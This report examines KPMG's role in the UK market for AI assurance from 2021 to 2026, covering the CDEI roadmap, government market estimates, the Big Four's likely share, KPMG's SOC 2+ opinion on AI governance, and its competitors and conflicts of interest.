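# KPMG and the UK market for AI assurance, 2021 to 2026

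## AI assurance and the government's 2021 plan for it

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An assessor might test whether a recruitment tool marks women down, or whether a hospital properly monitors the software that reads its scans, and then report the findings to the people who rely on the system. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to grow a market for these services, and from the start it expected large professional services firms to supply part of it. KPMG is one of those firms, and this report examines the part it actually plays in the market.

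KPMG UK is KPMG LLP, a limited liability partnership and, according to KPMG's *Meeting our Reporting Requirements 2025* (2026), one member of a global organisation of independent firms. A service sold by KPMG's American firm may therefore not be available in Britain. KPMG, Deloitte, EY and PwC are the Big Four, the accounting networks that dominate the audit of large companies and also sell tax advice and consulting. KPMG UK has much lower revenue than the British firms of Deloitte and PwC. City AM's *KPMG posts strong revenue growth in first UK-Swiss results* put its revenue at £3.6bn for the year to September 2025, including the Swiss business it merged with in October 2024. Deloitte reported £5.68bn for its UK firm in the year to May 2025, and PwC (2025) reported £6.35bn for the year to June.

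### What assurance is for

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government expert body, published the government's plan, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, on 8 December 2021. It released a short version for decision-makers alongside an extended version with the supporting research and examples.

The CDEI started from the problem that a company buying an AI system often cannot check the seller's claims, because it lacks either the information or the specialists. This creates an information problem, which is how to evaluate reliably and consistently whether the system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is how to get that evidence to the people who need it in a form they can use. A badge with no testing behind it solves neither problem, and a long technical report solves only the information problem if the hospital manager who needs it cannot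 follow it.

Trust is an attitude that people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system merits it. People run risks if they trust a bad system and lose benefits if they distrust a good one. The aim of assurance is what the CDEI called justified trust, where people trust a system that deserves it. Good assurance must therefore sometimes lower a buyer's confidence in a product, which makes it harder to sell to the company that made the product.

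In the CDEI's scheme, the first party is whoever is responsible for the system, such as its developer. The second party is whoever will use the assurance, such as an executive buying the system, and the third party is an independent provider, such as an AI auditor. In-house checking makes sense in some settings, and banks already do it as model risk management. But the CDEI argued that commercial interests will often make first- and second-party assurance insufficient. The case for a market depends on that argument, because outside firms would have much less to sell if developers could vouch for their own systems.

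The CDEI arranged assurance techniques by how much certainty their subject allows. Impact assessments, at the uncertain end, rely on judgement to anticipate what a system might do to people. The Canadian government's version is a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Impact evaluations examine the effects afterwards. Bias audits check a system's inputs and outputs for unfair treatment, while compliance audits compare an organisation's conduct with its own policies or the law. In certification, an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. Conformity assessment checks a product against its specification before it goes on the market, and performance testing measures it against numerical benchmarks. Formal verification, at the most certain end, proves mathematically that a system satisfies a requirement.

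### The accounting model

Assurance as a service began in accountancy, and the CDEI thought that accountants had set out its requirements most clearly. It adopted their five elements of an assurance engagement. These could apply, for example, when a bank buys a lending model from a supplier to decide who gets a loan.

The engagement needs three parties: the supplier, which is responsible for the model; the bank's executives, who will rely on the report; and a practitioner independent of both. Its subject matter must be identifiable and open to consistent measurement. The rates at which the model turned down men and women with similar credit records last year would qualify, but whether the model is "any good" would not. The engagement also needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the measurement, such as a maximum difference of two percentage points between the two rates. The evidence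 must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable, so the practitioner would want thousands of past decisions from the bank's own records rather than fifty that the supplier picked. Finally, the practitioner gives a conclusion that conveys the assurance obtained. It could state that the gap stayed within two points over the period tested, but not that the model is fair.

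Even this simple case presents difficulties. Good privacy practice is to collect little personal data, but comparing the treatment of men and women requires recording each applicant's sex. Someone also has to choose the two-point limit. The CDEI held that where a matter is open to dispute, the party relying on the assurance, in this example the bank, must set the criteria or at least agree to them. The applicants have the most at stake but are not among the three parties.

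Accounting firms already sell engagements with these five parts, and they employ people trained to gather evidence and put their names to a conclusion. A start-up may well have a better test for bias but would still have to build everything else around it. The CDEI illustrated assurance with the audit of company accounts by independent accountancy firms, and its *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), a post announcing the roadmap, described AI assurance as "a new professional services industry".

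The CDEI acknowledged limits to this fit, including the range of skills required. It expected audit professionals to assess compliance with regulations, data scientists to do the performance testing and formal verification, and risk specialists to judge risks and plan the response. Because the work crosses so many disciplines, it thought that no existing model of a profession, including accountancy, would fully carry over to AI assurance.

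A harder limit is that some questions about AI are too ambiguous or subjective for any standard to settle, and a fair outcome in marketing differs from one in medicine. Passing a test also shows only that a system meets its written requirements. The CDEI pointed out that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from errors in coding or testing. The bank's model could stay within its two-point limit for years even if that limit measured the wrong thing. Companies may also refuse to give assessors access to models and data for fear of losing trade secrets, which could prevent an assessment altogether.

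In *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) argued that the CDEI had still conceded too little. They said that accounting and cyber security are mature fields with settled rules, that neither is as broad as AI, and that standards take so long to write that new techniques may make them out of date. They added that until accreditation exists, providers in effect take on the risk if a system they have passed goes wrong. All of them worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI assurance, so they had a commercial reason to doubt that accountants' methods would be enough. Their point about speed is still a good one, at least for standards tied to a particular technique, but it has less force against standards for how an organisation manages its AI, which can outlast any one model.

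### Six priorities and a five-year vision

The CDEI found the existing market fragmented and named six areas for action.

| Area | Problem in 2021 | Action the CDEI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about risks to reputation | Companies that make, buy or use AI learn its risks and which of them they answer for |
| Market | Young, fragmented and geared to developers' needs | Government, regulators and companies shape a market that fills gaps in skills and incentives |
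| Standards | A crowd of efforts, often of little use for assurance | Standards bodies deliver common measures of risk and standards for managing AI |
| Profession | No clear model for building trust in assessors | Professional and accreditation bodies work out routes together |
| Regulation | Promising starts by a few regulators only | Regulators turn their concerns into requirements that an assessor can check |
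| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | Companies make room for researchers to study risks and develop techniques |

The plan relies heavily on standards. Without them, assessors have no agreed criteria, and accreditation bodies have nothing to judge certification schemes against. The CDEI wanted a standard for AI management systems first, which would cover how an organisation develops and uses AI rather than how a given system performs. Early sustainability certification had similarly focused on farming practices because they are easier to observe than farming's environmental effects. The CDEI also wanted common measures of bias, with the acceptable level decided in each context.

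The CDEI's own commitments were more modest, and the programme did not require anyone to buy assurance. The CDEI would publish a guide, build assurance into its projects with police forces, local government and defence bodies, advise policy teams, and set up a forum on accreditation. The forum was to include the national accreditation body UKAS, the computing society BCS, the accountants' professional body ICAEW and the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council.

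The CDEI foresaw a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", or by December 2026. "Strong, existing professional services firms" would supply it alongside start-ups and growing young companies. In the foreword, Chris Philp, then the technology minister, wrote of a new multi-billion pound industry. That forecast rested on an analogy with British cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4bn to the economy. The CDEI said only that AI assurance could reach that size if it followed the same course. BCS's *What is AI assurance* gives the government's later figures for the market as more than 500 firms and over £1bn in value. In 2025 the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* was still addressing barriers to the market's growth.

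The roadmap gave firms like KPMG a role as a class, but neither version mentions KPMG by name. The short version mentions PwC once, as the source of an estimate that AI would add 10.3% to UK GDP between 2017 and 2030. The suppliers that the CDEI named as examples of particular techniques were specialists such as Holistic AI, Etiq AI and Imandra. The launch press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, includes endorsements from the trade body techUK, the Confederation of British Industry and the British Standards Institution, but none from the Big Four.

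### The CDEI's own warnings

Early buyers of assurance cared mainly about their reputation and could choose what to have checked. A lender worried about bad press might commission an audit for bias by sex but not by age, then publish the good result. The CDEI called this ethics washing and said it arises because the commercial interests of companies that make and use AI can conflict with reliable assurance. It proposed defining requirements across the whole range of risks and holding organisations to them, but left open whether regulation should set those requirements.

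The CDEI expected conflicts of interest, among other tensions, to persist in any assurance system, even a mature one. It gave the example of credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis gave their top grade to mortgage-backed securities, ignoring the risk that the loans would fail together. The CDEI did not mention that the issuers of those securities generally paid for the ratings. This is the closest parallel with AI assurance, where the developer may well pay the assessor. Companies pay their own auditors too. The CDEI's other example of failure was Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. It gave none from company audit, the field it had borrowed its model from.

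The CDEI also gave a warning that applies directly to firms selling both audit and consulting. Without commonly accepted standards, it wrote, existing AI "auditing" was closer to advice, which was useful but depended heavily on the judgement of the so-called auditor. Of the five elements, such work lacks the agreed criteria. A customer who sees the word "audit" on a report may expect a finding against a benchmark and receive a consultant's opinion. Certifying a system on subjective judgement alone is worse, because it can create false confidence. The ambiguity remained when the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, later interviewed providers to review the market and found services ranging from light-touch advisory support to checks over a system's full life.

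### The 2022 industry survey

The CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), published a year after the roadmap, reported on the barriers to AI assurance that companies faced. It drew on two ministerial roundtables, one with AI developers and one with assurance providers, along with a techUK symposium, interviews and an online survey. The survey's 41 respondents came from three sectors, and each picked the three most pressing barriers in their own. According to its *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), the CDEI chose the sectors for their different dangers: discrimination in recruitment, cyber attack and fraud in finance, and loss of life in connected and automated vehicles.

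The ratings are a rough guide because there were so few respondents. The published tables also disagree in places. For example, the summary lists low awareness of standards among vehicle companies as a medium priority, but the sector's own table lists it as high. Lack of knowledge and skills, however, was consistently a high priority in all three sectors.

Many participants preferred outside tools and services to internal ones because they saw outsiders as impartial. They also doubted the quality of the tools and services available, since each provider might use different metrics, and they wanted certification or accreditation to show which providers were credible. Until such schemes exist, a well-known name probably helps a provider a good deal. Participants also asked for practical examples, and the CDEI later published a portfolio of case studies, though Computer Weekly noted that inclusion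 did not mean government endorsement.

Lack of demand was the other high-priority barrier in recruitment. Employers and agencies often buy their AI tools and may assume that the supplier has checked them; many participants did not know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves. Vehicle companies also reported weak demand, a lack of guidance on good practice, and no recognised way, such as a certificate or kitemark, to show customers that they had done the assurance work. They complained that relevant standards were not available, but many already existed, so the CDEI took this as a sign of low awareness.

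The finance sector had its own regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and long experience of audit. Its respondents gave high priority to regulatory uncertainty, a lack of guidance on good practice, and low awareness of techniques and standards. Yet participants from the sector suggested that its existing methods might be adequate for AI, and were somewhat hesitant about new standards. They lacked a clear account of how to adapt their existing audit and governance to AI, which is something a bank can ask its accountants about.

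## The 2024 market report and the Big Four's share

Almost three years after the 2021 roadmap, the government published its first estimate of the size of the market it was trying to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had by then taken over the CDEI's work, estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (GVA) of £1.01bn. GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it, so their sales must be higher. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) described roughly the same sum as the firms' revenue, which understates what customers pay.

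DSIT gave no figure for KPMG or for the Big Four combined. But its totals allow a rough upper limit on the four firms' share of the workforce, if the firms belong in the group where one would expect them.

### Who supplies the market

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, produced the economic estimate. For the rest of the study, DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 more from financial services, recruitment, and connected and automated vehicles. Thinks Strategy and Consulting held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Frontier's contract under the government's AI assurance programme was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts. The report was published on 6 November 2024, more than seven months after that contract ended, so its market data were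 already several months old.

Frontier sorted the suppliers into four groups: 84 specialised firms, which offer AI assurance as part of their core business; 182 diversified firms, which sell it among other things; 225 AI developers; and 33 in-house adopters, which use AI and do assurance work themselves. DSIT's market therefore seems to include some assurance work that no outside customer buys. The count excludes universities, charities and research bodies because they sell no commercial services.

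Specialised firms contributed £0.36bn of the GVA, a little over a third. That averages about £4.3m per firm, but most are small or medium-sized and many are tiny, so a few larger ones probably account for much of the total. DSIT took the number of specialised firms as a sign of rapid growth because the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study* had found only 17 shortly before. But that study covered the whole AI industry, and a search designed to find assurance firms would probably have found more than 17 in the same year. The fivefold rise may therefore be partly due to the difference in search methods.

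Developers form the largest group because they have the best access. They know how they built a model and what went into it, while an outside assessor has to ask. DSIT saw weaknesses in relying on developers, because they may lack legal, ethical or sociological expertise and their appetite for risk may differ from that of the people who use their systems. Focus group participants felt that assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a developer out to make a profit, and one woman wanted "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". Participants cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done.

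Thirty-five people are too few to represent the country, but their view supports the CDEI's earlier case for independent assessors. It does not necessarily support using accountants as assessors, because they also work for profit.

### How much the Big Four could have

Specialised firms and AI developers together employ 96% of the AI assurance workforce, by DSIT's figures. That leaves very few people for everyone else.

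| Supplier group | Firms | Share of workforce | Approximate staff | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised firms and AI developers | 309 | 96% | 12,070 | 39 |
| Diversified firms and in-house adopters | 215 | 4% | 500 | 2 to 3 |

The Big Four sell AI assurance alongside their main services, so they look like diversified firms. If Frontier put them in that group, their combined share of the workforce is at most about 4%, and it would be that high only if the group's other 211 firms employed nobody. If each of those firms employed one person, the Big Four would have around 290 people, or just over 70 each. The whole group would produce about £40m of GVA a year if its staff matched the market average of £80,000 each.

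These are small numbers for four firms of their size, and there are several reasons to doubt them. One is that the Big Four also build AI tools, so Frontier could have classed them as developers, in which case the 4% limit does not apply to them. The government's studies of the wider AI industry suggest that Frontier classed many large companies this way. In the earlier of those studies, diversified companies employed 47% of the people in AI jobs. In the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024*, companies dedicated to AI earned £4.9bn of about £23.9bn in total AI revenue, which leaves roughly 80% for the diversified ones. It would be odd if diversified companies had about half the staff in AI generally and almost none in AI assurance.

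The headcount of 12,572 is also uncertain. DSIT classified 60% of suppliers as small or medium-sized, which normally means fewer than 250 employees. The other 210 or so would then have at least 52,500 employees between them, four times the recorded workforce. So the headcount can include only those employees of large firms who work on AI assurance, and Frontier must have had some rule for separating them from their colleagues. Such a rule is hard to apply in an accounting firm, where the same person may examine a bank's payment system one month and its credit model the next.

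The way a study finds firms also affects which ones it counts. Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes an earlier project in which the consultancy and its partner glass.ai crawled the websites of more than two million UK businesses and used the firms' own descriptions of their services. If Frontier used a similar method for AI, it would have found a start-up that calls itself an AI auditor more easily than a Big Four team that sells the same work as model risk or technology risk. In DSIT's interviews, people in financial services did prefer the terms "risk management" and "governance" to "AI assurance".

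The 4% is therefore a calculation from rounded totals, and it depends on the rules in Frontier's annex for classifying firms and counting their staff, which DSIT's main text does not reproduce. The totals also do not show how the four firms divide whatever share they have, so KPMG's own share cannot be calculated from them.

### The forecasts for 2035

DSIT wrote in 2024 that the market could reach £6.53bn in GVA by 2035. In September 2025 the UK government's roadmap for third-party assurance raised this to £18.8bn. The market was worth £1.01bn in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

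Different assumptions account for at least part of the gap. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the market will reach the lower forecast if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the present barriers in place. The higher forecast assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Both start from the same £1.01bn, so the increase does not reflect a new count of firms or any growth between the two publications. The roadmap gives no workings for the £18.8bn.

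Ministers have not described either figure consistently. The roadmap's foreword forecasts a market of "over" £18.8bn if the barriers fall, while the written statement to Parliament on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gives "as much as" £18.8bn. The second wording suits a forecast that depends on favourable conditions. The £6.5bn in the 2024 study is the expected size of the market in a single year, but the title of the UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, makes it sound like a ten-year total.

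Even the trend forecast should be treated with caution, because a few years of growth from a very small base are a poor basis for predicting the next eleven. The evidence on demand is also imprecise. DSIT estimated the gap between suppliers' current turnover and what customers might spend at between £1.08bn and £5.05bn.

Analysts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in a paper that the think tank Social Market Foundation helped to publish, claimed that British AI assurance firms could bring in over £18bn a year by 2030. This is close to the government's estimate for 2035, though no published link connects the two. If the £18bn figure also measures GVA, reaching it would require growth of more than 60% a year from the 2024 level.

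The 2025 roadmap also gives two counts of firms. Its foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies "operating in the market", but its introduction says the 2024 analysis identified 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The other 363 are presumably foreign companies that supply British customers, though the government did not say so. If the 161 include all 84 specialised firms, which DSIT also described as UK-based, only 77 UK-based firms are of other kinds. KPMG UK, a British partnership, should be among those 77 if it was counted at all.

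No newer measurement had replaced these figures by mid-2026. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by the trade body techUK in June 2026, still valued the market at over £1bn in 2024 and nearly £19bn by 2035. The current debate therefore relies on data from before spring 2024, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

### What a measured share looks like

Company audit has the public market-share data that is missing for AI assurance. Companies name their auditor in their published accounts and disclose the fee, so anyone can calculate each audit firm's share. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, does this every year. According to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), the Big Four carried out 87% of audits in 2024 for companies in the FTSE 350, an index of 350 of the largest companies listed in London,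 and earned 98% of the fees. That year, 29 of those companies changed auditor, all from one Big Four firm to another.

According to the regulator, KPMG did 11% of the audits of public interest entities in 2024, down from 17% in 2020. This wider category includes listed companies, banks and insurers. KPMG still earned 18% of the fees in 2024 because its clients are larger than average. Firms outside the Big Four did 40% of the audits but earned about 9% of the fees. Measuring the AI assurance market by headcount or number of firms could be as misleading about who earns the fees as counting audits.

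Audit is an imperfect guide to AI assurance because the law requires large companies to buy audits. Sustainability assurance, in which an outsider checks a company's reporting on topics such as carbon emissions, is a closer comparison. It is new and has no single compulsory standard, and accountants compete in it with engineers, certification bodies and consultancies.

For its *Assurance of Sustainability Reporting Market Study Final Report* (2025), the FRC had the research firm Minerva Analytics collect FTSE 350 companies' disclosures from 2019 to 2023. The proportion of these companies buying sustainability assurance rose from 39% to 57% over that period. There were 59 providers in 2023, but 40 of them did only one or two jobs that year. The Big Four were the four largest providers, with 40% of engagements, up from 33% in 2019. Other audit firms had 4%, and providers that are not audit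 firms had more than half.

The FRC said the Big Four did not dominate sustainability assurance, but it was more concerned about the shift towards audit firms. Among FTSE 100 companies that bought sustainability assurance, the share using their own financial auditor rose from 25% to 37% in four years. Between 2022 and 2023, 14 FTSE 350 companies switched from a provider that was not an audit firm to one that was, while six switched the other way. Use of ISAE 3000, the accountants' general assurance standard, also rose, from 51% of engagements in 2019 to 69%.

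### Whether AI assurance will follow

Companies and their representatives told the FRC that they preferred the Big Four because the firms already knew the board through the audit and had the staff for large jobs. They also expected to save money by using one provider for both tasks. A forum of audit committee chairs added that investors would probably want a recognised name on the report. Many companies said they struggled to judge the quality of a new provider.

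DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK and no established way for buyers to check whether a tool or service works. It cited the World Privacy Forum's finding that 38% of the AI governance tools it had assessed mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could do harm. Without reliable checks, a well-known name matters more. Members of the public in the focus groups said they relied on familiar brands, word of mouth and kitemarks to judge technology in general.

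Almost all the business leaders surveyed had heard of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), which are ordinary work for an accounting firm. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only about a third knew of model cards, which are standard summaries of what a model does and where it fails, or of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Performance testing, which is not typical accounting work, was as familiar as compliance audits. But companies are more likely to buy services they recognise, and the Big Four already sell some of the best-known ones. Demand is also strongest in sectors that take risk seriously and use assurance routinely, notably financial services, a major field for auditors.

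Digital regulators interviewed providers and reported in the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) that larger ones were more likely to offer a full technical audit with recommendations written for the client. Smaller, less experienced providers often offered a lighter review of governance. Larger providers tended to work across many industries, though only a few of them operated globally. This suggests that big firms will not just handle the paperwork and leave the testing to start-ups. However, "large" here need not mean the Big Four, and the regulators did not name the firms they interviewed.

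The same interviews revealed weaknesses in large providers. They might lack expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition or recruitment algorithms, where a small specialist can know more. They also tended to help fix the problems their audits uncovered. Clients may welcome that, but a firm that later reassesses a system it helped to repair is partly judging its own work. Some providers seconded staff to their clients' teams to get access to systems and data. Firms that sell statutory audit have a further disadvantage, because a company that hires one for other services may narrow its own choice of future auditor, as the FRC has warned.

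The larger difference between AI and sustainability assurance is who needs it and why. A sustainability report goes to investors, often alongside the accounts, and the same audit committee may oversee both. Assurance of an AI system may be for the hospital that wants to buy it or the engineers who have to correct it, and neither has much reason to use the company's auditor. In many cases a developer will commission the work rather than a FTSE 350 board, so using a single provider saves less or nothing.

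Buyers in defence and security have quite different habits. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They found that intelligence agencies, which adopted AI before there was much of an outside market, do most of their assurance themselves and use external tools for specialised tests. The police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. The Ministry of Defence relies more on outside help, including from QinetiQ, a defence technology company that runs trials at 16 of its sites. Police bodies said they tend to return to the same few vetted suppliers because they cannot describe sensitive work to the whole market.

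Established relationships matter there too, but the suppliers that Karner and colleagues named are laboratories and engineering firms. If other sectors are similar, the Big Four's best prospects are listed companies and banks that want assurance over how they govern AI, and there is little reason to expect a share close to the firms' 87% of FTSE 350 audits. A rise towards their 40% share of sustainability work is more plausible in that part of the market, though even there nobody yet publishes the data on engagements needed to measure it.

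## KPMG's AI assurance service and its rivals, 2025 to 2026

By June 2025 KPMG's three Big Four rivals, Deloitte, EY and PwC, all had plans to start selling AI assurance, which they described to the Financial Times. The newspaper's report, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), did not name KPMG among them, and City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* named the same three firms. The trade site Consultancy.uk, in *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), attributed the plans to all four firms but gave the Financial Times as its source. Its article is therefore not evidence that KPMG had such plans by then, though KPMG may well have had them.

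Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, gave the newspaper two reasons for caution. An audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured failed. Models also keep taking in data and developing, so they may not always respond the same way in a given situation. Morgan thought none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. Morgan was talking about how much assurance any AI assurance service could give, though City AM took the comment to mean that EY was a long way from launching one.

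A firm can reduce both problems by assuring something narrower than the model, such as how a company approves and monitors its models. The accountant's conclusion then concerns the company's procedures, which can stay the same when the model changes. KPMG UK has taken this approach.

### What KPMG UK sells

KPMG UK's service is called "Assurance of AI". *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI*, a KPMG brochure published in January 2026, announced that the firm was introducing a formal opinion on companies' AI governance and controls, and added, "Watch this space." Controls are the checks a company builds into its work, such as requiring a second person to approve a change.

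The opinion extends an existing product, the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Companies that run services for others, such as payroll or data storage, often buy one. KPMG's version, SOC 2+, adds criteria from its Trusted AI framework. The firm acknowledges that no regulation requires external assurance of AI, so it sells to companies whose customers ask for it.

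According to KPMG's *Trusted AI services*, the firm developed the framework in 2017 and it includes more than 150 controls. *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a guide that KPMG's UK firm issued in March 2026, sets out the framework's ten pillars: accountability, transparency, explainability, data integrity, reliability, security, safety, privacy, sustainability and fairness. The guide lists risks under each pillar, such as a model's performance eroding over time, but does not list the controls. It also defines safety and security in identical words. This matters because KPMG uses the framework as a benchmark for formal opinions as well as in marketing.

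KPMG calls the benchmark the Trusted AI Risk and Control Framework on its current service page. The firm offers to evaluate clients' AI governance, strengthen their controls and provide independent assurance over their use of AI.

The American firm appears to have led an earlier launch that is easy to confuse with this one. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, reported that KPMG had announced a suite of AI assurance services on 25 September 2025. Both executives quoted were leaders of KPMG US, though one also had a global role, and the suite included assurance under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security scheme. KPMG UK uses the same AI Trust brand, and its March guide refers readers to the American firm's website for details. Some services overlap, including tests of controls and assessments of new systems as a company installs them. But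 the American firm lists statistical testing and model validation as distinct services, while KPMG UK advertises testing and validation only in general terms, and there is no clear evidence that it sells the whole suite.

KPMG UK's own list mixes several kinds of work, and a buyer needs to know which one it is getting.

| Type of work | What KPMG UK offers | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Designing AI governance, writing policies, building controls | Recommendations or working controls |
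| Readiness review | Checking whether controls are documented and where the gaps are | A list of controls and a plan for fixing them |
| Technical testing | Testing the controls on AI models | Test results, mainly for the client's own use |
| Formal assurance | A SOC 2+ opinion on AI governance and controls | An independent report that the client can show its customers |

Only the formal opinion gives an outsider a conclusion to rely on. KPMG UK names no client that has bought one, and no assurance report by the firm on an AI system appears to be public. The firm may still have sold such opinions, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports privately with customers, but nobody outside those relationships can judge the quality of the work.

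### How an engagement would run

KPMG issues its SOC 2 reports under the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The standard excludes consulting, which it describes as work generally done only for the client's benefit. If a company uses AI to screen job applications for employers, for example, the employers may want to know whether the company manages the system properly.

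KPMG would first decide whether it could accept the job. It would need a competent team and no reason to think it would breach the independence rules. The criteria would have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the employers would need access to them. KPMG has not published its 150 controls, so it would probably have to set out the relevant ones in the report. If the company withheld so much that KPMG probably could not reach a conclusion, KPMG would have to turn the job down as an assurance engagement.

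The company would then describe its controls and state that they met the criteria. One control might require two managers to approve every update to the screening model after a test for bias. KPMG would check whether the control was well designed and in place, and could not rely on the staff's word alone.

Next it would test whether the control had worked throughout the period, perhaps a year. If the company had updated the model 40 times, an auditor might pick 15 updates and look for the bias test and both approvals. The auditor would also have to check that the list of 40 was complete, because an update missing from the list could not be picked. In its brochure, KPMG reports a notable increase in problems with this kind of information across the controls reports it analysed.

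The assurance team might need a data scientist to judge whether the bias test was any good. The standard allows the team to use experts, but the partner in charge must understand the field well enough to evaluate their work and remains responsible for the conclusion.

Finally, the company's managers would confirm in writing that they had disclosed everything relevant, and KPMG would form its conclusion. If three of the 15 updates had skipped the bias test, KPMG might give a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls met the criteria "except for" this failure. Serious and widespread failures would require an adverse opinion. If KPMG could not get enough evidence, it might have to give no opinion.

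The standard allows two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, which KPMG is offering, requires enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor states the conclusion positively, as an opinion that the controls met the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, which may consist largely of questioning staff and analysing trends. The auditor concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material problem, and must warn in the report that this assurance is substantially lower. Neither level normally comes with a number, so a reader cannot translate "reasonable" into, for example, a 95% chance that the conclusion is right.

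KPMG's brochure says that its clients' customers increasingly ask how they can know that the AI works properly. Even a clean opinion from KPMG on governance and controls would leave out much of what an employer wants to know, because the recruitment company could follow every procedure while its model still rejected good candidates.

The opinion also covers a past date or period. KPMG would have to respond if it later learned of facts that would have changed its report, but it would have no duty to look for them. The opinion therefore only partly addresses Morgan's concern about changing models. An opinion on the control over updates should stay useful longer than a test of one version, but it cannot show that managers kept following the procedure after the auditors left.

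Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, said in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that the international version of the standard can be applied to AI, but that whether it is sufficient is open to debate. The standard covers how an auditor should gather evidence and report on it but contains no criteria for judging an AI system.

### What the rivals sell

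Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner for algorithm and AI assurance, believes assurance can help establish whether a system operates as designed, whether its data represent the people it will affect, and whether the controls around it are adequate, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (Umesh, 2026) reports that Deloitte has since expanded its AI Controls and Assurance services, though it is unclear how much of the new range the British firm sells.

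In June 2025, PwC UK was already assessing individual tools for clients, for example by checking chatbots for accuracy and bias. It planned to launch a broader AI assurance service "soon". EY was also preparing a service, though Morgan had reservations. These statements are more than a year old, and all three firms may offer more now.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) competes with KPMG's SOC 2+ by certifying organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both assess the organisation rather than a particular model. KPMG uses its own criteria, whereas BSI uses a public standard that other certification bodies also use, so a buyer can compare two certified suppliers. KPMG can offer more detail, because a SOC 2 report describes the controls and any failures that the auditors found, while a certificate gives only the result.

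Certification bodies also have a standard for their own work, ISO/IEC 42006. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* explains that the standard covers audits against ISO/IEC 42001 but not AI assurance in general, so it does not cover KPMG's opinion.

The specialist Holistic AI starts with the technology. Its chief executive, Emre Kazim, described three layers of assessment: the first is highly technical, the second covers controls and responsibilities, and in the third the client decides how much risk to take. KPMG's formal opinion corresponds mostly to the second layer. An employer worried about how a recruitment model treats women would learn more from a good technical test, but one choosing among suppliers might prefer an established audit firm's opinion on how each supplier manages its models.

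### The case for and against KPMG

According to KPMG's *Controls Assurance*, the firm's UK team already has more than 600 specialists and issues over 150 controls reports a year. A company that buys a SOC 2 report from KPMG could extend it to cover AI without finding another assessor or giving a second team access to the same systems.

KPMG analysed more than 180 controls reports from 2024 to 2025 and found that 15% had a qualified opinion, down from 20% the year before. A qualified opinion means that the auditor found a significant failing. If these were KPMG's own reports, as its brochure implies, the figures suggest that its auditors are willing to criticise paying clients. The rate may be different for AI assurance, because AI governance is harder to judge than, for example, whether a company promptly closed the accounts of staff who left.

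Independence rules give KPMG another, more limited advantage. Anyone who claims to follow ISAE (UK) 3000 must meet professional ethical requirements, while a start-up that makes no such claim may have no comparable code. However, the FRC's stricter Ethical Standard applies only to engagements that the FRC has specified as being in the public interest. ICAEW's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2021) reported that the FRC had specified none by March 2021. For most other work, use of the standard is voluntary. Unless the FRC has since specified AI assurance, KPMG can provide it without being as independent as a statutory auditor must be.

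The most serious objection is that KPMG offers, on the same page of its guide, both to design, document and help implement AI controls and to test and report on such controls. If one client bought both services, KPMG would be judging its own work against its own framework, so a weakness in the framework could go unnoticed in both the design of the controls and the tests.

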